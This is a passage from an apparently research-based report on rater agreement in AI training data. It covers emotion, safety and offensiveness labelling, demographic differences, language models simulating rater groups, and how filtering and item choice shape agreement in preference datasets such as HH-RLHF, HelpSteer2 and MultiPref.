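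To check the labels, two more native speakers of each language labelled a sample of the scenarios. Alpha between the new and original labels ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 for text and from 0.69 to 0.77 for scenarios with an image. These values are very high for emotion labels, partly because Dai and colleagues compared the new raters with a majority label, in which individual mistakes have mostly cancelled out. Still, people who share a language can evidently agree well about scenarios chosen because people from other cultures would probably see them differently.

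### Safety labels from 104 Americans

Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated their Group Association Index on two datasets. The first, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters in the United States judged every conversation on 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The dataset's creators removed 19 raters as unreliable, leaving 104.

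Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "unsafe" to any of the 16 questions. This definition is reasonable, but it lets occasional mistakes have a large effect. A rater who wrongly answers "unsafe" 2% of the time would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe.

Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Among racial groups, only Latine raters had an index significantly different from 1 (1.14). Combinations of race and gender differed more.

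| Group | Raters | Within-group alpha | Agreement with other raters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men had the highest index, and the only one in the table that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often in the whole pool, so they differ from other raters partly because they are more lenient. Latine women agreed with one another even more than White men did, but they also agreed more with raters outside their group, which lowers their index.

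Asian women agreed with raters outside their group more than with each other. The category may be too broad. Homan and colleagues found opposite tendencies among South Asian and East Asian women, which would lower the alpha of a group that combines them.

The difference between 1.26 and 0.54 is striking, but it compares two groups of only nine raters each. The permutation test accounts for the small group sizes, but it does not establish that nine raters represent all White men or all Asian women in the country.

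### Offensiveness labels from eight world regions

The second dataset, D3, has far more raters. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries for *D3CODE* and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated about 35 social media posts on a five-point scale, so every post had at least three ratings from each region. Prabhakaran and colleagues treated a rating of 3 or more as "offensive".

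| Region | Within-group alpha | Agreement with other regions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab culture | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and nearby countries) | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

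The first six regions had an index significantly above 1, and the first three remained significant after the correction. What people find offensive therefore depends somewhat on where they live. The bottom two regions may contain distinctive groups that don't show up in a regional average. In the Sinosphere, raters aged 30 to 50 had an alpha of only 0.033, while those over 50 had an alpha of 0.137 and the index of 2.2 mentioned earlier.

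Another high index rests on little data, even though it comes from a large dataset. The 41 raters who described their gender as neither man nor woman had an index of 2.17, and Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend giving such raters priority in recruitment. D3's posts came in about 130 batches, each with its own set of raters, so if raters were assigned to batches at random, only about six pairs of these 41 people would have judged the same posts. Recruiting more of them is sensible, but mainly to find out whether the result is real.

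### What such low alphas can support

All these safety and offensiveness labels fall short of content analysis standards for reliability. The highest alpha in either table is 0.238, and Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. That minimum concerns whether one rater can stand in for another, so labels with a low alpha can still support conclusions about a group with many raters.

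If offensive and inoffensive labels were equally common, the figures for Sub-Saharan Africa would mean that two raters from the region agree on 57% of posts, and that a rater from the region agrees with an outsider on 55%. The index of 1.36 here amounts to a difference of only two percentage points. With thousands of raters, researchers can distinguish this difference from zero, but it is small for any two people.

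Low alphas also limit what researchers can conclude about single items. The average of three ratings from one region has a reliability of 0.22 to 0.33, so researchers cannot use D3 to tell what Western Europeans think of a particular post. Reaching the reliability of 0.75 discussed earlier would take 18 to 32 ratings per post from a region. DICES-350 has fewer raters in total but more per item. For each conversation, the average rating from the nine White men has a reliability of about 0.72, and the average from all 104 raters about 0.95.

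Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha is low on DICES-350 partly because it overcorrects for the two-to-one ratio of safe to unsafe labels. This effect is probably small. At that ratio, an alpha of 0.17 means two raters agree on about 63% of conversations. If the labels were evenly split, the same agreement would give an alpha of 0.26, which is still low.

A low alpha is not evidence of cultural differences either, because raters with similar backgrounds can also disagree. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three research assistants, all women in their mid-twenties and native English speakers, labelled 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* for eight emotions. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, barely higher than the figures for whole world regions.

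Much of this disagreement had ordinary causes. One of the women marked an emotion in only 184 sentences and left most of the others blank. When Ohman and Koufakou counted the blanks as "no emotion", her agreement with the other two was close to zero. On the sentences she labeled, her agreement was about five times higher. Other disagreements were largely about wording. For one sentence, a rater chose anticipation and fear, while another left the standard emotions empty and wrote "pessimism". The two had read the sentence in much the same way, which the low alphas do not show.

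### How well background predicts a person's labels

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels from 1,484 raters for four tasks, including rating the offensiveness of comments and the politeness of emails. It records the raters' gender, race, age, occupation and education. According to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), POPQUORN is unusual because its creators sampled people specifically to study how raters' characteristics affect labels.

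Pei and Jurgens found that raters' backgrounds influenced their labels in all four tasks. They argue that in the more subjective tasks, the differences reflect valid views, not mistakes. They also compared their labels with those in existing datasets and concluded that a demographically skewed group may have produced the existing labels.

The average differences are real but small. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) calculates them for a large part of the POPQUORN data. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above the overall average, about a fifth of a step on the original five-point scale. White raters' scores were 0.018 below the average, and men's and women's scores were both within 0.006 of it.

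If background shapes labels, knowing a rater's background should help a model predict that rater's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) by adding layers for demographic groups to a neural network that predicted individual raters' labels. The added layers did not significantly improve the predictions, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025). Occhipinti and colleagues report that, in 2025, Orlikowski's team found that a rater's past labels predicted their judgements better than demographics did.

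*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much of the variation in labels background explains, based on a joint analysis of DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN. Any one demographic trait accounted for at most 1.7% of the variation among labels for the same item in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 6.2% in D3CODE. Raters from the same group agreed with each other at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

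### Why both findings can be true

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 60% of devout raters and 40% of secular raters find a joke about religion offensive, and the pool is split equally between the two groups. Knowing a rater's group raises the chance of guessing their label correctly from 50% to 60%. Background explains 4% of the variation in the labels. Two raters from the same group agree 52% of the time, and two from different groups agree 48% of the time.

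Most devout raters find the joke offensive and most secular raters don't, so a majority vote would give opposite results in the two groups, even though all these figures suggest that background hardly matters. With 100 raters from each group, the 20-point difference would be about three times its standard error, so a researcher could be fairly confident that it was real.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing each label into three parts:

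label = average for the item + shift due to background + individual remainder

In the example, the background shift is 0.1 in either direction, so it contributes 0.1², or 0.01, to the variance. The individual remainder contributes 0.24, which is 24 times as much. But averaging many labels from raters of one background cancels out the individual remainders and leaves the shift. In the average of 100 devout raters, the variance from individual remainders falls to 0.0024, about a quarter of the contribution from background. This is the distinction between random and systematic disagreement, except that most of the "random" part here is people's own opinions, which are unrelated to their demographic group.

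With two groups of equal size, background would explain 6.2% of the variation, the figure in D3CODE, if about 62% of one group and 38% of the other found a post offensive. The D3CODE figure is also an average over posts, so groups could still disagree strongly on some of them. If region explained 25% of the variation for a quarter of the posts and none for the rest, the average would be about the same, and on the contested posts 75% of one group and 25% of the other could find a post offensive.

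The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group. Anyone who assumed that every devout rater was offended by the joke would be wrong about 40% of them. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the groups don't differ because group membership predicts individual answers poorly. The second mistake is probably worse for a developer who trains on pooled labels, because a reward model learns from averages. Replacing all the secular raters with devout ones would shift the average even though nobody could reliably guess how any one of them would answer.

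### Asking language models to answer as a group

A developer who cannot recruit raters from some group might ask a language model to answer as a member of it. Two studies from 2026 tested how well this works.

Wang and colleagues had nine language models predict whether particular raters would find a text offensive, with and without the rater's demographic profile. The profile made almost no difference to predictions for individuals, with average accuracy, weighted so that guessing would score 50%, at 58.7% without it and 58.9% with it. It helped much more in predicting the share of all raters who would be offended, where the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.132, and to 0.128 when the models also had to reason about how the profile might matter.

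This fits the argument about averages, but knowledge of the groups may not be the main reason for the improvement. The profiles seem to have helped partly by indicating that people disagree. A model that sees only the text has little basis for predicting different answers from different raters, so its predictions for one item tend to be all yes or all no. Profiles provide a basis for varying the predictions, which makes them more accurate when raters are divided. Other results in the study support this reading. When the models directly estimated the share of people a text would offend, they put it below 10% for 37% of items without profiles and for 26% with profiles and reasoning. The true proportion was 17%.

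Occhipinti and colleagues asked 23 openly available models to rate comments, tweets and emails, and compared the models' answers with the full range of answers from each group of raters. When given no profile, the chat-trained models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than less educated ones.

Adding a profile made little difference to the chat-trained models on average, but it improved their match with some groups and worsened it with others. Telling a model to answer as a Black rater moved its answers further from those of real Black raters, most of all for offensiveness. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the match fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women.

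The models seem to have applied stereotypes. Black raters' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the average, but telling the chat-trained models to answer as a Black rater raised their ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments almost exactly as other people did, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found emails slightly less polite than the average rater did, but telling the models to answer as an Asian rater made them rate emails as more polite.

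Versions of the same models without chat training did better for every group when given a profile. Occhipinti and colleagues think this was partly luck. Without a profile, these versions' offensiveness ratings were too high, and most profiles lowered them, although the profile of a Black rater raised them very slightly.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Wang and colleagues averaged their results over all groups, and an average gain could coexist with losses for Black or Asian raters. They also found that models predicted when a group would react unusually to a particular text only slightly more often than chance. A developer who uses such a model to fill a gap in the rater pool could therefore add labels that are attributed to a group but represent its members worse than labels produced without a profile.

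## Agreement in preference datasets and how preference differs from emotion labelling

Researchers could compare groups of raters on emotion, safety and offensiveness labels because several people had judged the same items. Many preference datasets lack this overlap. Where it exists, published agreement coefficients range from about 0.25 to nearly 0.9. Much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the items and filtered the labels.

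### Which preference datasets have overlap

Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset is among the best-known preference datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers in the United States chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. The worker chose one, and the conversation continued from it. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody can calculate an agreement coefficient from the labels.

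PRISM, a dataset from 2024, has the same limitation. Its participants answered detailed questions about their backgrounds, but each rated only the replies in their own conversations. An analyst can see what people from different countries preferred, but not whether they would have disagreed about the same replies.

Researchers can create overlap in an existing dataset by having new raters judge its pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students per pair, and found an alpha of 0.40. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study that tracked mouse movements to see how raters read, reports an alpha of 0.25 for new labels on the same dataset. Its raters chose the same response as the original crowdworker 59% of the time.

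Two other datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, had several raters per pair from the start. MultiPref contains 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 contains 12,000 pairs with three to five. The public versions originally gave only one combined label per pair, but Zhang and colleagues later released the individual labels, so agreement can be measured over the whole pool. Comparing groups also requires information about the raters. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a rare example of preference data with both individual labels and rater information.

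Data with both multiple ratings per response and information about raters' backgrounds are easier to find when people rate one response at a time. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether chatbots support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses, with about five raters per response, and reported their demographics. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria rated how culturally appropriate 9,738 chatbot replies were, with three raters per reply.

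### Reported agreement

Early reports gave agreement between raters as a percentage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that raters choosing between two summaries agreed 72% of the time in the training data, close to the 72.6% for InstructGPT's training raters. InstructGPT's second set of raters agreed more often, even though Ouyang and colleagues had not given them the screening test. Raters can therefore reach this level of agreement without screening, although the two sets may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

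Anthropic's figure of 63% measures agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, so it is not comparable with these figures. Bai and colleagues called that agreement poor. They had selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. If the workers shared standards that the researchers did not, they could have agreed with one another much more often than that.

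Later studies more often corrected for chance. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had Nvidia's raters choose between the two responses directly, on a six-point scale running from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a successor with 40,476 samples in 13 languages. For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) collected preferences over text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) had raters judge questions from PRISM, not the responses.

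The values marked with "≈" in the table are conversions from percent agreement, assuming random names and no ties.

| Data | What raters did | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | chose between two summaries | several on a subset | 72% (≈ 0.44) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | ranked responses | several on a subset | 72.6% and 77.3% (≈ 0.45 and 0.55) |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | chose between responses; researchers checked some | one, plus a researcher's | 63% (≈ 0.26) |
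| HH-RLHF, relabelled by students | chose A, B or neither | 2 | alpha 0.40 |
| HH-RLHF, relabelled in the reading study | chose between responses | several | alpha 0.25 |
| MultiPref | chose A, B or a tie, with strength | 4 | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | scored each response from 1 to 5 | 3–5 | weighted kappa 0.39 on the difference |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, all labels | chose, with strength | 3–5 | weighted kappa 0.49 |
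| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | the same | 3 at most | weighted kappa 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | chose, with strength | several | weighted kappa above 0.8 |
| Omni-Reward | chose by a written criterion | 3 | alpha 0.70 |
| PRISM questions | judged whether a question needs a subjective answer | about 16 | alpha 0.21 |
| Arabic replies | rated appropriateness from 1 to 5 | 3 | weighted kappa 0.54 |

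Most of the unfiltered coefficients for choices between responses lie between 0.25 and 0.55, well below Krippendorff's thresholds but above the figures for offensiveness in the previous section. Comparisons within the table are risky because it contains different types of coefficient. The weighted kappas square the distance between two answers, so, like alpha with the interval distance, they can penalise disagreement about how much better one response is as heavily as disagreement about which response is better.

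### How filtering raises agreement

The labels in HelpSteer2-Preference initially had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They also dropped pairs where the average of the three labels rounded to zero, another 22%, and kappa reached 0.878. They concluded that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

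Keeping only the most similar labels for each pair raises the coefficient, even when the labels are worthless. Suppose five raters choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three will always choose the same response, so if the analyst keeps the three most similar labels, agreement is perfect on every pair. To find out whether the filtered labels are reliable, a developer would need to ask new raters to judge the remaining pairs.

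The same filter can hide a minority view. Suppose three devout raters all call a prayer "better" than some practical advice, and two secular raters all call the advice "better". The three most similar labels are those of the devout raters, so a three-to-two split enters the training data as a unanimous choice. With two devout and two secular raters, any three labels would span four points, and the filter would remove the pair. In both cases, the filtered data does not show that the groups disagreed.

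HelpSteer3-Preference reports weighted kappas above 0.8 separately for each part of the dataset, including the multilingual part. Its predecessor reached this range only after filtering. High agreement among people who judge Korean responses and among people who judge French ones would not show that the two groups share preferences, unless some of them had judged the same pairs.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's data also show how filtering out ambiguous pairs affects alpha. Their students could prefer either response slightly or strongly, or neither, on a scale from −2 to 2. Dsouza and Kovatchev classed the 13% of pairs with answers at least three points apart as ambiguous. Removing those pairs raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.64, while alpha on those pairs alone was −0.99. The negative value follows from the definition of ambiguous, because two answers can only be three points apart on this scale if the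 students chose opposite responses. When two raters always disagree and each response is chosen half the time, alpha is −1 whatever the pairs contain.

The alpha of 0.701 in Omni-Reward also needs careful interpretation. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of samples because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific, and a further 15% because the raters could not agree on a preference. They do not state whether they calculated alpha before or after removing the contested samples. If they calculated it afterwards, 0.701 describes only samples on which the raters could agree.

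Omni-Reward's raters were three doctoral students in computer science who also co-wrote the paper. Jin and colleagues argue that the raters' narrow background matters less than usual because each comparison came with an explicit criterion, which leaves less room for cultural differences in interpretation. This is probably true of the choices between replies. Devout and secular raters could easily agree on which of two replies to a mourner gives more practical steps. But someone still has to choose that criterion, and in this dataset the same three people wrote the criteria.

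### How the choice of items changes agreement

Agreement also depends on which pairs raters see. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model with a setting that makes its output more varied. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, where one summary came from a baseline model and the other from a person. If the two summaries in each pair are randomly labelled A and B, these figures correspond to alphas of about 0.3 and 0.6 for the same kind of rater doing the same task. Agreement reached 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons, but discussion breaks the requirement that raters work independently.

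Kraus and Kroll deliberately chose difficult items. They had run two classifiers, programs meant to detect controversial questions, on 7,795 questions from PRISM. The classifiers gave the same answer for 87% of the questions, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, because both rarely called a question controversial. They drew 50 questions from the 988 that only the stricter classifier had flagged. Eighty people then each judged whether ten questions needed a subjective or value-based response, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no".

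The resulting alpha of 0.21 is therefore an estimate of agreement on borderline questions, not on PRISM as a whole, and it does not concern preferences between responses. It is still useful for choosing between the classifiers, which was Kraus and Kroll's purpose. Most answers leaned towards "yes", so they chose the stricter classifier. Their raters all had a university degree and lived in one of six mainly English-speaking countries, to match the expected users of a business product.

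In the Arabic ratings, agreement varied by topic, and alpha was lowest for questions about gender and modesty (0.458) and about politics and sect (0.470). Altinisik and colleagues also read the written explanations for the 50 replies that divided raters most. Each reply had received both a 1 and a 5, and the raters on both sides usually gave coherent reasons. In one case, a chatbot refused to write a post criticising the hijab. Two raters gave the refusal a 5 because it respected Islamic values, while a third gave it a 1 for failing to do the task.

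Topics with low alpha did not always have many sharp splits. Politics accounted for 13% of the prompts and 28% of the 50 sharpest splits, but gender accounted for 17% of the prompts and only 10% of those splits. The low alpha for gender must come mostly from smaller disagreements, or from replies that differed less in quality.

Some of the sharpest disagreements between raters had little to do with values. When a reply about polygamy implied that a man may have at most two wives, two raters gave it a 1 because the Quran permits four. A third gave it a 5, apparently without noticing the mistake. Altinisik and colleagues think that training or expert review could reduce such disagreements.

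The study cannot show whether raters from different regions disagree more than raters from the same region. The three people who rated a reply usually came from different countries, so alpha mostly measures agreement across regions, and there is little data on agreement within a region to compare it with. A developer could fix this by having two or more raters from each country judge the same subset of replies.

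### Why raters disagree about responses

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed account of why raters prefer different responses. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters chose different responses and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

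The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | a request to act as a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on choosing a necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | a list or headed sections | 20% | 32% |
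| Aesthetic taste | two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | a simple or a technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | whether to explain how to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | two objections to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
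| Errors | an incorrect mathematical claim | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. Their categories make this plausible, and three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset into them with reasonable agreement (alphas of 0.68 and 0.62). But the team inferred the causes from the responses, not from the raters. If one response is long and the other short, raters may have different tastes in length, or they may find the two equally good and guess. Asking the same raters again would help distinguish these cases, because a guess is more likely to change than a preference.

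The most common cause of disagreement, length, has no obvious connection with culture. Every country probably has some users who want detail and others who want a quick answer. Differences over safety and refusals seem more likely to follow religion or nationality. They were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts originally written to provoke harmful replies, and almost absent from HelpSteer2. A developer who calculated cross-group agreement only on prompts like those in HelpSteer2 could therefore find no cultural differences simply because few prompts raised questions of value.

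### How reward models score contested pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on every label should give two responses nearly the same score when raters split evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset and scoring 500 held-out pairs.

The test compares a randomly chosen contested pair with a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. If the reward model has learned where people disagree, the gap between its scores for the two responses should usually be smaller in the contested pair. By chance, it would be smaller half the time. For the Bradley-Terry model trained on every label, it was smaller 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2. Training on majority votes gave 46% and 48%. For two much larger public reward models, tested on MultiPref, the figures were 49% and 40%.

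A small gap is therefore useless as a sign that people disagree. One likely explanation is that the network learns which features raters favour on average, rather than how they split on each pair. Length and formatting are easy features to detect. If contested pairs often differ greatly in length, as the list of causes suggests, a general preference for longer responses would produce large gaps on those pairs.

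Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that predicts an average score and a variance for each response, instead of a single score. A large variance means people are likely to disagree about the response. Contested pairs stood out 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted raters' choices as accurately as before. This is an improvement, but the model would still miss many contested pairs, and it doesn't identify who disagrees.

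Language models acting as judges, which now produce many preference labels, had the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge given a commonly used prompt picked a clear winner for 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed. When raters were divided over whether the chatbot should answer or refuse, the judge favoured the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who replaced a divided panel with this judge would therefore get labels that mostly favoured answering.

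### Ranking two responses instead of describing one

The agreement and background checks in the previous section came mainly from tasks in which a label describes one item, such as a video that a rater marks for whether the face shows contentment. A preference label ranks two responses, so it depends on both.

Alpha still works if each pair of responses counts as one item, and cross-group agreement works if both groups judge the same pairs. The regression needs a larger change, described earlier, which replaces the general group effect with the difference between the responses' features. Differences in raters' strictness lower agreement on ratings, but they would cancel out if the same people chose between two responses. Among the Arabic raters, for example, the strictest gave average scores between 1.0 and 2.1, and the most lenient gave between 4.0 and 4.3.

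Preference labels also don't record how good either response is. Suppose both replies to the bereaved user contain a prayer, one short and one long, and every rater prefers the short one. Devout raters like both replies, while secular raters like neither. Alpha and cross-group agreement are both 1, and the chatbot learns to offer short prayers to everyone. Nvidia's raters could mark both responses as invalid, but the researchers excluded those labels from the preference data. A better safeguard is to ask raters which response is better and whether each is acceptable, then compare the groups on both questions.

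To test how closely rating and choosing match, Dsouza and Kovatchev had students rate responses one at a time and, on another occasion, choose between the same responses in pairs. Some students made the choices first. The students agreed with each other about equally on both tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 for the direct choices and 0.38 for choices worked out from the ratings. This counts against the common belief that people judge pairs more reliably than single responses.

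The individual answers matched less well. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, counting "neither" as a separate answer. Across pairs, disagreement about the ratings and disagreement about the choices correlated at just 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks measure related but different things. Some of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency, which they could not measure because students did not repeat the same task. Either way, a developer cannot use high agreement on ratings to identify pairs that will produce reliable preferences.

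Other comparisons between the two formats are harder to interpret. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 when people graded responses from 0 to 4, and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.421 when they chose between two responses. But in Nvidia's data, direct choices had the higher coefficient, 0.49 against 0.39 for differences between scores. Graded responses range from terrible to excellent, which tends to raise a chance-corrected coefficient, whereas the two responses in a pair may be almost equally good. Nvidia's raters still consistently favoured one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal, so direct choices can reveal distinctions that a five-point scale misses.

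### Several qualities in one answer

An emotion question usually concerns one quality, even if raters understand the emotion word differently. A preference combines judgments about accuracy, tone, length, values and whatever else the rater notices. Two raters can agree that reply A is warmer and reply B more informative, yet choose differently because they weight these qualities differently. They can also make the same choice for opposite reasons.

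Alpha on the overall choice is still a valid measure of whether raters would give the same training labels, but neither it nor cross-group agreement can show which quality raters disagree about. A developer can find out by asking about each quality separately and calculating a coefficient for each. HelpSteer2 already has some of this information, because its raters scored every response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness. The raters who chose directly between responses also wrote a justification.

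With such data, the background regression can use the separate judgements to predict the overall choice:

log-odds of choosing A = a × (difference in warmth) + c × (difference in information)

The analyst estimates a, the weight on warmth, and c, the weight on informativeness, for each group. Suppose devout and secular raters agree closely about which replies are warm and which are informative, but a is 2 for devout raters and 0.5 for secular ones, while c is 1 for both. If reply A is one point warmer and reply B is one point more informative, the log-odds of choosing A are 1 for devout raters and −0.5 for secular ones, so about 73% of devout raters and 38% of secular raters would choose A. The groups differ in how much warmth matters to them, or in how much they think it should count in a "helpful" answer.

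Accuracy needs separate treatment because raters can be wrong about it. Errors played a part in 14% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. If one group misses a false statement that the other notices, the difference is real, but a developer should not treat it as a preference to respect. Checking the facts before calculating agreement would remove much of this confusion. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts carefully, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses with broken links.

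### Arbitrary names and real positions

The labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, unlike an emotion label such as "contentment". If the analyst assigns them at random, as described earlier, neither label is rare and a group's overall rate of choosing A is meaningless.

A response's position on the screen is not arbitrary, however. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written the second response more often, or that raters may have favoured what they read last. The separate helpfulness scores also favoured the second response, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because raters gave those scores while looking at both responses.

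In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the first response won 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first responses also received slightly higher ratings when students saw them alone, where position could not have had an effect, so they probably were somewhat better. For alpha and cross-group agreement, shuffling the order separately for each rater is enough, as noted earlier. In a regression, the analyst can add a term for position and let it differ between groups, in case one group reads the second response less carefully.

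In one half of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response, while in the other they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. This difference doesn't affect agreement as long as everyone who judges a pair has the same instruction. But if an analyst puts both halves into one regression without reversing the labels in the second, a feature that raters disliked could appear to be one they preferred.

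### Responses from a model, prompts from the rater

Emotion researchers usually collect a fixed set of videos or texts. In a preference task, a language model writes the responses, so the items change whenever the model does. Anthropic used three types of model to collect HH-RLHF and, in the last stage, updated them about once a week. As responses improve and become more alike, agreement may fall even if the raters are as careful as before. A developer should therefore calculate alpha separately for each model version and repeat a fixed set of pairs to check whether the raters have changed.

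The model also limits which disagreements can appear. Suppose a chatbot includes religious language in 1% of its replies. If a developer samples pairs of replies at random, only about 2% will have religious language in exactly one reply. Even if devout and secular raters made opposite choices on all of those pairs and identical choices on the rest, cross-group agreement would be 0.96. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a regression would have only about 100 such pairs for estimating the effect of religious language.

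That agreement figure correctly describes the training data but is a poor guide to whether the groups want different things. To find out, the developer can write or generate extra pairs that differ in religious language, directness or other features likely to divide people. The developer should calculate alpha separately for these pairs, because including them in the main figure would make the rest of the dataset look less reliable than it is.

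In HH-RLHF and PRISM, raters write the prompts themselves, so they know what they wanted, while a second rater has to guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this problem for InstructGPT, whose raters mostly judged responses to prompts that other people had sent to OpenAI. They asked raters to infer what the user intended and to skip prompts that were too unclear. The new raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 59% of the time, perhaps partly because they were reading someone else's conversation.

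Emotion research has a similar difficulty when observers judge whether a student is bored. For preferences, an analyst should report agreement among outside raters separately from their agreement with the person who wrote the prompt. If outside raters agree with one another but not with the writer, they probably share an interpretation that the writer did not intend.

Comparisons between groups are least reliable when raters write their own prompts. Devout people may ask more questions about faith, and their choices will then differ from those of secular people partly because the conversations differ. Agreement between groups can't be calculated unless both groups judge some of the same pairs. A regression can use one label per pair if the developer assigned pairs to raters at random, but here the raters chose their own prompts. Adjusting for topic helps only as far as the topics capture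 how the conversations differ. It is safer to sample prompts from each group and have members of both groups judge the same response pairs for all of them.

### Where the two tasks are alike

Some preference questions closely resemble emotion labelling. If a developer asks whether a reply sounds empathetic, or which of two replies sounds warmer, raters are judging an emotion that a text expresses, much as they would judge the emotion in a face. For ratings of one reply, the methods from emotion research apply unchanged. The labels have fixed meanings, some raters are stricter than others, and normalised cross-kappa can separate a difference between cultures from the general difficulty of judging warmth. For a choice between two replies, the methods still need the changes for pairs, but raters are judging only one quality.

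The findings on contentment in Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City are a good reason to run such a check before using one country's raters to define an empathetic tone. They are not direct evidence about chatbots, because text gives different clues from a face and readers may also judge whether a machine should offer comfort.

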